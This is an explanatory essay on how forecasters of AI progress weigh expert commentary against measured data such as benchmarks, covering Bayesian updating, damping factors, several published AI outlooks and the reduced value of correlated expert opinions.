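# Damping expert opinion relative to empirical evidence when forecasting AI futures

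## What it means to damp expert opinion

Damping expert opinion means letting it move a forecast less than it would if taken at face value. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) do this to the published views of researchers and commentators but give full weight to measurements such as test scores and chip purchases. The simplest method is to multiply the experts' effect on the forecast by a fixed number below one. Other forecasters give expert opinion full or extra weight.

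Suppose a forecaster puts a 30% probability on fast AI progress over the next few years. Then a new model far outscores its predecessors on a respected benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and a well-known researcher writes that progress will be fast. Both suggest a higher probability, and the forecaster has to decide how far each one should move the 30%.

A similar case occurred in November 2026. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported the main finding, that since October 2025 Anthropic's internal models had gained points about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's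 whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. Both of these opinions cited METR's measurement.

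### Sorting words before numbers

Hard data are measurements that do not depend on anyone's forecast, such as benchmark scores, purchases of computing power and employment counts. Expert commentary consists of published statements by people the forecaster has chosen for their knowledge of AI. One document can contain both. METR's speed-up estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is hard data. The same study also says that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but METR called this a guess, so it counts as commentary. Hard data can still be imprecise. 凤凰网 reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were.

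The distinction between hard data and expert commentary differs slightly from an older one in the forecasting literature. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into statistical ones, such as extending a trend, and judgmental ones, such as surveys and prediction markets. When an expert extends a trend to 2030, the past scores are hard data, but the published extension is a forecast and so counts as commentary, however much arithmetic went into it.

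A scenario here is one of a set of mutually exclusive descriptions of how AI develops, with probabilities that sum to 100%. The opening case has two, "fast progress" and "anything slower". Planners often use the word more loosely. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers five narratives that deliberately overlap, since the real future may contain elements of each. They are useful for testing policies, but a forecaster cannot divide 100% among them.

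The boundary between scenarios must also be precise enough to check later. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) defined "a threefold acceleration" as a two-year period before 2029 in which the relative increase in effective compute is at least as large as it was over the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power that developers use for a model with the savings from better algorithms. The definition is clumsy, but it ensures that people who disagree are making forecasts about the same event.

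### One update on the data alone

The prior is a forecaster's probability before counting a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Here the prior is 30%. A prior does not need much support. For example, *Chapter 8* of an online study of AI's long-run effects starts every hypothesis at 50%.

What carries the forecaster from prior to posterior is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Say the benchmark jump had a 60% chance of happening this quarter in the fast scenario and a 30% chance in the slower one. The likelihood ratio is then 2. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability for divided by the probability against:

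- A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7.
- Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 6 to 7.
- Odds of 6 to 7 are a probability of 6/13, or about 46%.

The benchmark alone therefore raises the forecast from 30% to 46%. Many forecasters do this calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so they can add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. A log-odds of zero is a probability of 50%. With natural logarithms, the prior is −0.847 and the benchmark adds 0.693, so the total is −0.154, which converts back to 46%.

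The size of a jump is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio, which depends on how much more probable the jump was under one scenario than under the other. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure, and most of the tasks are in software. Between 20 April and 8 May 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability more than doubled, from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that was running in those same weeks, already expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. For a forecaster who shared that expectation in both scenarios, the only news was that the rise came more than seven months before the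 year's end.

In the 2025 pilot, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions) how various hypothetical results would change their probability of a threefold acceleration. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would have changed their forecasts little, since many of them already expected such scores by 2027. If AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The experts' median would rise from 20% to 20.5%, an odds ratio barely above 1. These ratios are rough because they come from medians in a sample of eighteen people, but they show that two groups can differ widely in how strongly they think the same result supports a forecast.

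Evidence can also move a forecast in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no model reached that horizon, so the result has a likelihood ratio below 1 for any fast scenario that required it.

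### Three policies for the researcher's statement

Thursday's statement also has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely this researcher would be to publish it if progress will be fast than if it will not. The ratio is close to 1 for someone who has predicted fast progress every year for a decade, but it could be large for a known sceptic.

The damping factor, written λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the log-odds contribution of expert commentary; at one half, the statement moves the log-odds half as far. Hard data keep their full contribution throughout, so the benchmark's +0.693 stays put whatever happens to the researcher. A forecaster can then follow one of three policies:

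- *Damp*: set λ below 1, so that commentary moves the log-odds by only part of its face value.
- *Give full weight*: add the whole contribution of the commentary, exactly as for a benchmark score.
- *Amplify*: multiply the contribution by a number above 1, so that commentary moves the log-odds by more than its face value.

The phrase "face value" matters here because a forecaster who could estimate a statement's likelihood ratio perfectly would already have allowed for the researcher's habits, employer and sources, and damping would count the same doubts twice. A fixed λ only makes sense as a correction to a first estimate that tends to be too high. Amplifying likewise assumes that the first estimate tends to be too low.

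Forecasters seem to differ in how they treat an expert verdict. In the pilot, participants also considered a hypothetical in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Given that, the eight experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, up from a starting probability of 20%, so their odds at least quadrupled. Some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Damping may explain part of this difference, but a superforecaster could also believe the panel completely and still doubt that replacing researchers would triple the pace, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. The survey medians are not enough to separate the two explanations.

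### Damping, ignoring and choosing

A forecaster ignores experts only when λ is zero. The difference between zero and any positive value matters most where there is little to measure. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is scarce and that subjective expert assessment may be the best evidence available. A forecaster with λ at zero would have almost nothing to update on there.

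Working forecasters tend to fall somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and Halstead's November forecast, explained in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that it does not simply trust the experts because they disagree widely and most seem not to have thought much about the question. The group instead builds a model on benchmark trends. Even so, one member moved the model's median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, based on their own judgement about unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data.

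People also seem to defer only partly to experts outside AI forecasting. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. The estimated weight they gave a human expert's recommendation was 0.55, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.71. This weight resembles the damping factor λ, but it averages two forecasts, so the result always lies between them. For example, someone at 46% who hears an expert say 70% ends up at about 59%. λ scales how strongly the expert's statement counts as evidence, so the result can fall outside that range.

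Adjusting λ also does not help a forecaster decide which expert to believe. A month before Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicted that models would be superhuman at large-scale engineering within a few years, without becoming dramatically different in nature. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Both predictions support "fast progress" if it means faster engineering, but they conflict if it means superintelligence, and halving the weight of each does not show who is right. For that, a forecaster needs a way to tell experts apart, such as performance weighting, which weights each expert by accuracy on questions whose answers are known.

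### Why the choice is hard for AI

In weather forecasting, one could set λ by collecting thousands of past statements, checking what happened, and keeping the value that would have worked best. No such record exists for long-range AI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, points out that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or better) until it arrives. Good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI forecasts. AI researchers know the field and superforecasters know forecasting, but the study finds "no empirical basis for weighting them". When Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled specialists for a research agenda in 2020, validating partly unresolved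 forecasts was already among the top priorities. The same poll, itself a collection of expert opinion, favoured statistical methods, with judgement as a supplement.

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of several signals, and their ratings give mixed support for damping. They rate trends in computing power and capital investment high and specific predictions of when AGI will arrive low, which seems to favour damping. But they also give a high rating to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, which comes partly from expert surveys. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts.

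The data also change quickly enough to make expert commentary outdated. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecast less than three months before METR's study, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from that study. An expert's statement from August could thus be misleading by November through no fault of the expert. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

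Many of the best-informed experts work for companies with a stake in the forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In the panel's spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100 at all. The most bullish developers were talking about 2027 and 2028, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap, and commercial interest may explain some more. But employees also see unreleased models and internal productivity records that outsiders do not, and Sarma and colleagues regard those productivity records as the most informative evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a company researcher's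 bullish post reflects inside knowledge rather than salesmanship.

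## How published AI outlooks combine experts and data

Most published AI outlooks use both data and expert commentary, but few state how much weight they give expert opinion. Readers can sometimes work it out. This is easiest with AI2050, a small online study that starts every hypothesis at 50%, because its chapter *Evidence Assessment* prints the whole update rule.

### An implied factor of about one half

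AI2050 applies 120 sources to six questions, such as whether AI progress will keep accelerating and whether AI will displace more jobs than it supports. Each source has a quality score, made up of authority (40%), methodology (30%), recency (20%) and replication (10%), and a separate score for relevance. If the source supports a hypothesis, the rule adds this amount to the log-odds, and if the source opposes it, the rule subtracts the same amount:

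(quality − 0.5) × relevance

The study also lists average quality scores for eight categories of evidence. Technical benchmarks have the highest average, 0.812, and expert opinions have the lowest, 0.652. Suppose an average benchmark and an average opinion both have a relevance of 1:

- The benchmark moves the log-odds by 0.812 − 0.5 = 0.312, a likelihood ratio of about 1.37.
- The opinion moves them by 0.652 − 0.5 = 0.152, a likelihood ratio of about 1.16.
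- Dividing 0.152 by 0.312 gives 0.49.

Starting from 50%, the benchmark would raise the probability to about 58% and the opinion would raise it to about 54%. So an expert opinion counts for roughly half as much as a benchmark of equal relevance. AI2050 never states this factor, but it follows from the scores. The same calculation works for the other categories:

| Category | Average quality | Shift in log-odds at relevance 1 | Factor relative to benchmarks |
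|---|---|---|---|
| Technical benchmarks | 0.812 | 0.312 | 1.00 |
| Large empirical studies | 0.798 | 0.298 | 0.96 |
| Systematic reviews | 0.785 | 0.285 | 0.91 |
| Government assessments | 0.771 | 0.271 | 0.87 |
| Single case studies | 0.703 | 0.203 | 0.65 |
| Historical analogies | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0.61 |
| Theoretical arguments | 0.668 | 0.168 | 0.54 |
| Expert opinions | 0.652 | 0.152 | 0.49 |

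The factor of 0.49 depends heavily on the 0.5 subtracted in the rule, for which the study gives no reason. Subtracting 0.4 instead would give experts a factor of 0.61, subtracting 0.6 would give them 0.25, and subtracting nothing would give them 0.80.

The 0.49 also differs from λ, which scales an estimate of how strong the evidence is. The AI2050 rule has no such estimate and uses the quality of the evidence instead. Suppose a carefully run benchmark produces exactly the score that both the fast and the slow scenario predicted. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not move the forecast, but the rule would still add as much as 0.312. The relevance score could correct this if it accounted for how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, but the study's criteria for relevance are only that a source be specific, measurable, falsifiable and clearly connected to the hypothesis.

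The rule can understate strong evidence, and it mishandles poor sources. If quality and relevance cannot exceed 1, no single source can add more than 0.5, a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. That is too low even for the benchmark jump in the opening example, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. A source with a quality below 0.5 also counts against whatever it supports. A poor blog post arguing for fast progress would therefore make fast progress look less likely, when a bad argument should normally just have little effect.

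The rule also treats all the sources as independent. AI2050 uses 20 sources to give continued acceleration a 91.1% probability, or log-odds of 2.33. If overlap halved the information in those sources, the log-odds would be 1.16 and the probability 76%. The quality score may even reward overlap, since its replication part includes citation counts and agreement with the consensus. The study resamples its sources 1,000 times to produce a range, but resampling cannot detect an error that most of the sources share.

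The printed code also contains an error that resets the log-odds to the prior before each source, so only the last source would count and no hypothesis could exceed about 62%. The published 91.1% must come from a version that adds up the sources. These problems don't make a factor of one half wrong, but AI2050 is better read as an example of how someone might arrive at that factor than as evidence for it.

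### Probabilities set by judgement

*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) is an outlook for European decision-makers by the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit. It assigns a 5% probability to a plateau in AI capabilities over the next 36 months, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to accelerated progress. The institute's staff monitor four drivers: new architectures, autonomous agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics.

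Each driver has several signals, each with a confidence grade. The grade is "High" for scores on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, and "Low-Medium" for demonstrations of world models, meaning systems with a lasting internal picture of their surroundings. AI tools produce the readings, and the institute's experts review them. A table beside the architecture signals lists seven outside experts' AGI timelines, which range from the mid-2020s for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "not within 2 years" for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

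According to the full study of the same title, the institute turns this material into percentages through "structured judgment" rather than a mechanical formula. The institute weights the four drivers roughly equally and treats the automation of AI research as the swing factor between the 50% and the 45%. The method includes no numerical weight for the experts, and the confidence grades have no stated numerical effect.

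Experts still have some influence. The first reason in the study for the 45% is that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect very powerful AI between 2026 and 2028. One reason for the 5% is that no major expert predicts stagnation. LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, who both doubt that scaling up current systems is enough, are in the table of experts but not among the reasons for the 50%. The study does describe expert opinion as split.

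The lab leaders' views also enter the forecast through the signals. The institute's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research includes a description by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a feedback loop at the company. That signal has a confidence grade of "Medium-High", based on "multiple credible indicators from lab leaders". A forecaster who damped only the table of experts would therefore still give full weight to some of the same people's commentary.

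Once the institute has set its probabilities, new expert statements seem to matter less. The study lists eight kinds of event that would prompt a new estimate, such as scores above 90% on three agent benchmarks or a METR time horizon above 24 hours. An expert's change of mind is not on the list. The nearest item is an AGI announcement by a major lab, which an independent evaluation must verify. The triggers still leave room for judgement. One requires several labs to report that AI writes most of their code, along with a documented case of AI substantially improving AI. The institute's web page already reports the first part for Anthropic and OpenAI, and its probabilities are the same as the study's.

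The AI Futures Project also relies on judgement, but it publishes more of its working. In the summer of 2026, it forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimated the date in three ways, one based on METR's time horizons, one on the leading AI company's revenue, and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the group combined the results accordingly. Uplift had the most weight, partly because it is easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one.

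Expert opinion enters this model through its parameters. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the gain from AI, measured as uplift minus one, appeared to be doubling about every 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used 5 months, partly in deference to two researchers who thought the gain was growing more slowly. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the gain had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 15 months at the surveys' pace and 21 months at Kokotajlo's, so choosing 5 months delayed the forecast by about half a year. The surveys also relied partly on opinion, since employees estimated how much faster AI made them.

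Kokotajlo also became somewhat more confident after noticing that the three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be, because Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters for all three methods.

Halstead instead used their own opinion to damp the output of a model built largely on data. The model gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which multiplies the log-odds by about 0.48 and 0.63.

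### Experts alone, or models alone

deslop.media's *The AI Speedometer* uses only experts. The site places about 80 people on 58 questions, based on dated public quotes, and leaves a blank where someone has not taken a clear position. The questions concern five conditions:

- AI keeps improving.
- The build-out of power, chips and financing continues.
- The spending turns into revenue.
- The job market absorbs the disruption.
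- Governments stay out of the way.

For each condition, half of an expert's stance comes from one headline question and half from the average of the more specific ones. Each of seven scenarios is a particular combination of the five conditions. An expert who contradicts any part of a scenario adds nothing to its score, while one who agrees with some parts and is silent on the rest adds partial credit. The site then divides the score by the number of experts who addressed any of the scenario's conditions, so a scenario does not score lower just because fewer experts addressed it.

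Keeping each person's answers together preserves the links between them. Suppose half the experts expect better AI with weak revenue, and the other half expect stalled AI with strong revenue. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages would give a 25% chance of better AI with strong revenue, although none of the experts expects that.

Hard data have no direct weight in this scheme, so a benchmark result matters only if it leads an expert to say something new in public. deslop.media calls its output "a map of disagreement, not a forecast", which seems right. If 60% of the experts who took a position favour a scenario, its probability could still be far from 60%. Frequent commenters fill more of the grid, and only a couple of the experts have said anything usable about government. A forecaster could treat the map as one piece of expert commentary, but would still have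 to estimate its likelihood ratio and choose λ.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that gives human experts no formal weight. It reports the unweighted median of four language models' probability estimates for various catastrophes, so a model that forecasts especially well gets no extra weight. The institute chooses the models by their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and takes at most one from each model family.

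On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. The four answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their mean was 5.25%, so using the median slightly reduced the influence of the lowest answer.

The institute reports its human panel's answer to a similar question, 2%, for comparison, but does not combine it with the models' 6%. A reader who wants a single number has to choose how to weight the two. Equal weights in log-odds give about 3.5%. The 6% probably also partly reflects human opinion, because language models are trained on text that includes much expert commentary.

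AIRO is more informative about how hard data should affect its forecast. The models predicted the top score on the capabilities index for March 2027, with a median of 176. They then forecast risk again, with each model assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Readers therefore know in advance roughly how far a strong benchmark result would move the forecast. Asking the models a similar question about expert statements, such as what they would forecast if a known sceptic became alarmed, would make the weight on experts just as visible.

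### Weights stated outright

None of these outlooks declares a fixed damping factor for expert commentary, and published AI outlooks in general seem to leave it implicit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, came close in an older review of ten AGI forecasts. Its staff divided the forecasts into those from explicit models and those from human judgement, and gave each forecast a weight within its class. For the judgement class, the weights reflected how likely the staff thought it was that each forecaster was well calibrated on this question:

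| Judgement-based forecast | Weight | Probability of AGI or similar by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers (2022) | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch AI gave eight members of Samotsvety five times as much weight as a survey of 738 AI researchers. This heavily discounts knowledge of AI without a forecasting record, and Epoch AI stated both the size of the discount and the reason for it. But the weights are averages of personal guesses, which sometimes differed widely. Among the model-based forecasts, three staff members gave weights of 0.42, 0.76 and 0.83 to Cotra's model based on the computation needed to produce intelligence in nature.

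The review does not assign a weight to models relative to judgements, which would be the closest equivalent of λ. That weight would have mattered a great deal, since the weighted models gave a 27% probability by 2050 and the weighted judgements gave 57%. Epoch AI's explanation is that models mainly help people form a prior, while judgements resemble posteriors that may already take the models into account. Combining them could therefore count the models twice.

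Some trackers outside AI are more explicit about how they treat commentary. Convex's *Scenario Engine*, a commercial system for following economic scenarios, scores news claims by how specific they are. A claim with a number or date scores 1.0, a claim about direction scores 0.5 and vague sentiment scores 0.2. Convex uses these scores only when looking for new scenarios. Once it is tracking a scenario, it updates the probability with a formula that uses economic and market indicators but not commentary.

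An AI forecaster could divide the work the same way. The UK government likewise used expert judgement to help construct its five narratives. The drawback, as with a λ of zero, is that the probabilities would hardly change on questions with few measurements, such as catastrophic risk.

*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The AI in the title refers to systems that make forecasts. For six events, the group publishes the experts' median probability alongside a version that corrects for their pessimism. Such a correction shifts forecasts in one direction, whereas λ shrinks the effect of both hopeful and gloomy statements. The correction makes sense only if experts tend to err in a known direction, and readers who doubt it can still use the original median.

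## Sorting the evidence and removing repeats

Before damping expert commentary, a forecaster should work out what each statement adds to the evidence already available. Two researchers may both write that progress will be fast, one after using an unreleased model and the other after reading public benchmark results. Discounting both statements equally would give the first too little weight or the second too much.

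### Four kinds of statement

Most expert statements about AI fall into four categories. A single interview can contain all four, so it is best to sort each claim separately.

| Kind | Example | How to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of unpublished facts | An engineer says an unreleased model finished a month-long project | As evidence for the fact, allowing for the chance that the report is wrong |
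| Interpretation of public data | A researcher argues that a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data | As a change to the likelihood ratio of the data |
| Bare forecast | "AGI by 2028", without reasons | As expert commentary, grouped with similar forecasts and damped |
| Statement serving an interest | A founder tells investors that AGI is near | With a likelihood ratio close to 1 |

When someone reports an unpublished fact, the forecaster has to estimate both how likely the fact is and how reliable the speaker is. Suppose the month-long project has a 60% chance of happening in the fast scenario and a 15% chance in the slower one, so the fact itself would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that the engineer would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 10% if it did not. The probability of the engineer reporting it is then 58% in the fast scenario and 22% in the slower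 one, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. This ratio already includes the doubt about the engineer, so λ should not account for it again. If the company later publishes the result, the measurement should replace the report.

When a researcher interprets public data, only the argument is new. If the leak looks real, the benchmark jump is easier to explain without fast progress, and its likelihood ratio might fall from 2 to 1.3. The researcher doesn't need a separate entry. This only works if the forecaster can check the argument. An argument the forecaster can't assess is better treated as a bare forecast. Emrik, commenting on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), warns that people often think they are responding to technical reasons when they are really deferring to the person who gave them.

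The factor λ is mainly for bare forecasts, because their reasoning isn't shown and the forecaster has only general grounds for trusting them. When someone repeats their own old forecast, the repeat adds little, so the entry should cover only what has changed.

When a statement serves the speaker's interests, it helps to ask whether they would have made it anyway. Suppose a founder who is raising money would tell investors that AGI is near 95% of the time in the fast scenario and 90% of the time in the slower one. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which raises a 46% forecast for the fast scenario to about 47.5%. Suppose the same founder would admit to a slowdown 1% of the time in the fast scenario and 5% of the time in the slower one. An admission would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lower the forecast from 46% to 15%.

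Some statements fit two rows of the table. An engineer with shares in the company may report a real fact and also profit from it. It makes sense to enter the engineer's statement as a report, with a higher chance that it is false. If the engineer would claim success in half the cases where the project had failed, the likelihood ratio drops from 2.6 to 1.3.

Even after this sorting, a statement can carry less information than it seems to, for four reasons: repetition, shared error, selection and incentive.

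### Repetition

Experts often react to data that the forecaster has already counted. For example, a forecaster who treated METR's November study, the AI Futures Project's forecast and Patel's essay as independent evidence would have counted some of METR's evidence three times.

In any scenario, the chance of seeing both a benchmark result and a researcher's statement is the chance of the result multiplied by the chance of the statement *given that result*. The statement's likelihood ratio should therefore compare how likely the statement is in a fast world and in a slower one, assuming the result has already come out in both. A researcher who predicts fast progress after every record score would do so in both worlds, so the prediction has a ratio of 1. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, who study corroborating evidence, warn that overlooking this kind of dependence leads people to double-count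 evidence and become overconfident in the conclusion.

Repeats are harder to spot once they have passed through several people. Clarke suspects that few of the people who state AI timelines have worked them out independently, and that all the knowledge behind them may come from the same ten or so people. In a reply, Evan Gaensbauer recalls more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain capability. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and a couple of them traced it back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Their reports should count as one piece of evidence, even though Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

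Experts can help by saying what they would think without deferring to others. The essay *Independent impressions* recommends keeping one's own impression separate from an overall belief that also takes other people's views into account, partly to avoid information cascades, in which people copy each other's conclusions. A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter says that these figures are close to a view without deference and that including deference would make the median somewhat later, but finds the two hard to separate after talking to so many people.

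### Shared error

Experts who never quote each other can still be wrong for the same reason, such as trusting the same misleading benchmark. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information this costs. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

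The effective number of experts is how many independent experts would provide the same information. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation keeps the effective number below 2, because it approaches 1/ρ as the group grows, where ρ is the correlation.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average error of n experts has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and that of m independent experts has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. In effect, each expert's error has an individual part and a part that all the experts share. Averaging tends to cancel the individual parts, but the shared part remains however many experts are added. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein,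 1991) explains why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. At a correlation of 0.5, the tenth expert raises the effective number by less than 0.02.

This version of the formula assumes that errors are jointly normal and average zero, with the same variance for every expert and the same correlation for every pair. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the same variance expression holds without normality or equal correlations, as long as one uses average variances and covariances and looks at the average performance of all groups of a given size. They still assume that errors average zero, which is a bigger problem for AI forecasts. If every expert expects AGI five years too early, their average will also be five years too early, and the formula won't show this.

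The cap also applies only to averages, not to everything a group can do. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents who all copy one common vote some of the time and otherwise vote independently. Their effective number is capped, but their majority vote still responds more and more sharply to the evidence as the group grows, because of the times when they vote independently.

#### How large the correlation might be

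Economists have enough resolved forecasts to measure ρ. Diebold and colleagues used a survey of US professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. According to the formula, 40 such forecasters count as about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.5 to 1.7 for inflation.

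No such record exists for AGI, and the wide disagreement among AI experts does not show that their errors are independent. Under the formula's assumptions, the expected variance of the experts' forecasts around their own average is σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose their AGI dates have a standard deviation of 10 years. That spread fits a ρ of about 0.17 if the standard deviation of an individual expert's error is 11 years, and a ρ of 0.75 if it is 20 years.

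In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model experts as people who weigh the same pieces of information, and find that the correlation between those pieces is central to how correlated the experts are. They also cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* who estimated how many pages the magazine would sell. Correlations between judgments can overstate how much experts repeat one another, because experts also agree when they are all right. A low correlation is not always good either, since experts in Broomell and Budescu's model who make more random mistakes are also less correlated.

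Shared reading can quickly raise the correlation between experts' errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives a formula for this correlation among AI agents that forecast from partly shared documents. If all the agents share half of their input, and shared and private inputs are equally unreliable, the correlation is 0.5. If they share 70%, it is 0.84. AI experts who follow the same few benchmarks and newsletters may well be in this range, though people do not combine what they read as neatly as the formula assumes.

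Conversation can distort the average as well. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) gives an example with three experts whose initial forecasts of 1, 5 and 3 average 3. Suppose the other two each talk only to the expert who said 5, and then all three report the average of the forecasts they know. They report 3, 3 and 4, and the average rises to 3.33. If the expert who said 1 were in the middle instead, it would fall to 2.67. In both cases the average moves although nobody has learned anything new about the subject. Fernandes finds that, among sparsely connected groups, those arranged around one central expert distort the average most. If Clarke is right about the ten people, AI forecasting may have a similar problem.

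Unanimity is also less reassuring when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Fourteen such advisers are all wrong about once in 20 million questions if they are independent, but about once in 66 if the hidden variables behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5.

### Why one fixed factor cannot fit every case

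Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a version of the formula for log-odds, so it translates directly into a damping factor. If N experts are interchangeable, each one's contribution gets a weight of

κ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here κ corrects for calibration. It is below 1 for experts whose probabilities tend to be too extreme and above 1 for experts who are too cautious. The correlation ρ is now between the experts' log-odds for a given outcome. A single expert simply gets κ. With κ at 1, the weights are:

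| Number of experts | Weight of each, ρ = 0.2 | Weight of each, ρ = 0.5 | Weight of each, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The right discount therefore depends on how many experts the forecaster counts. At a correlation of 0.5, a factor of one half is right for three experts. It is too low for one well-calibrated expert, who should count in full, and too high for ten, who would count as five independent experts instead of 1.8. Suppose the forecast stands at 46% and ten experts each make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2. A fixed factor of one half would raise the forecast to 96%, while the weights in the table would raise it to 75%.

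In simulations with up to ten experts, Kahn also tested a forecaster who ignores the correlation between them. This forecaster did as well as the full model when the experts were independent, but when they were correlated, the forecaster's accuracy fell steeply as more experts were added.

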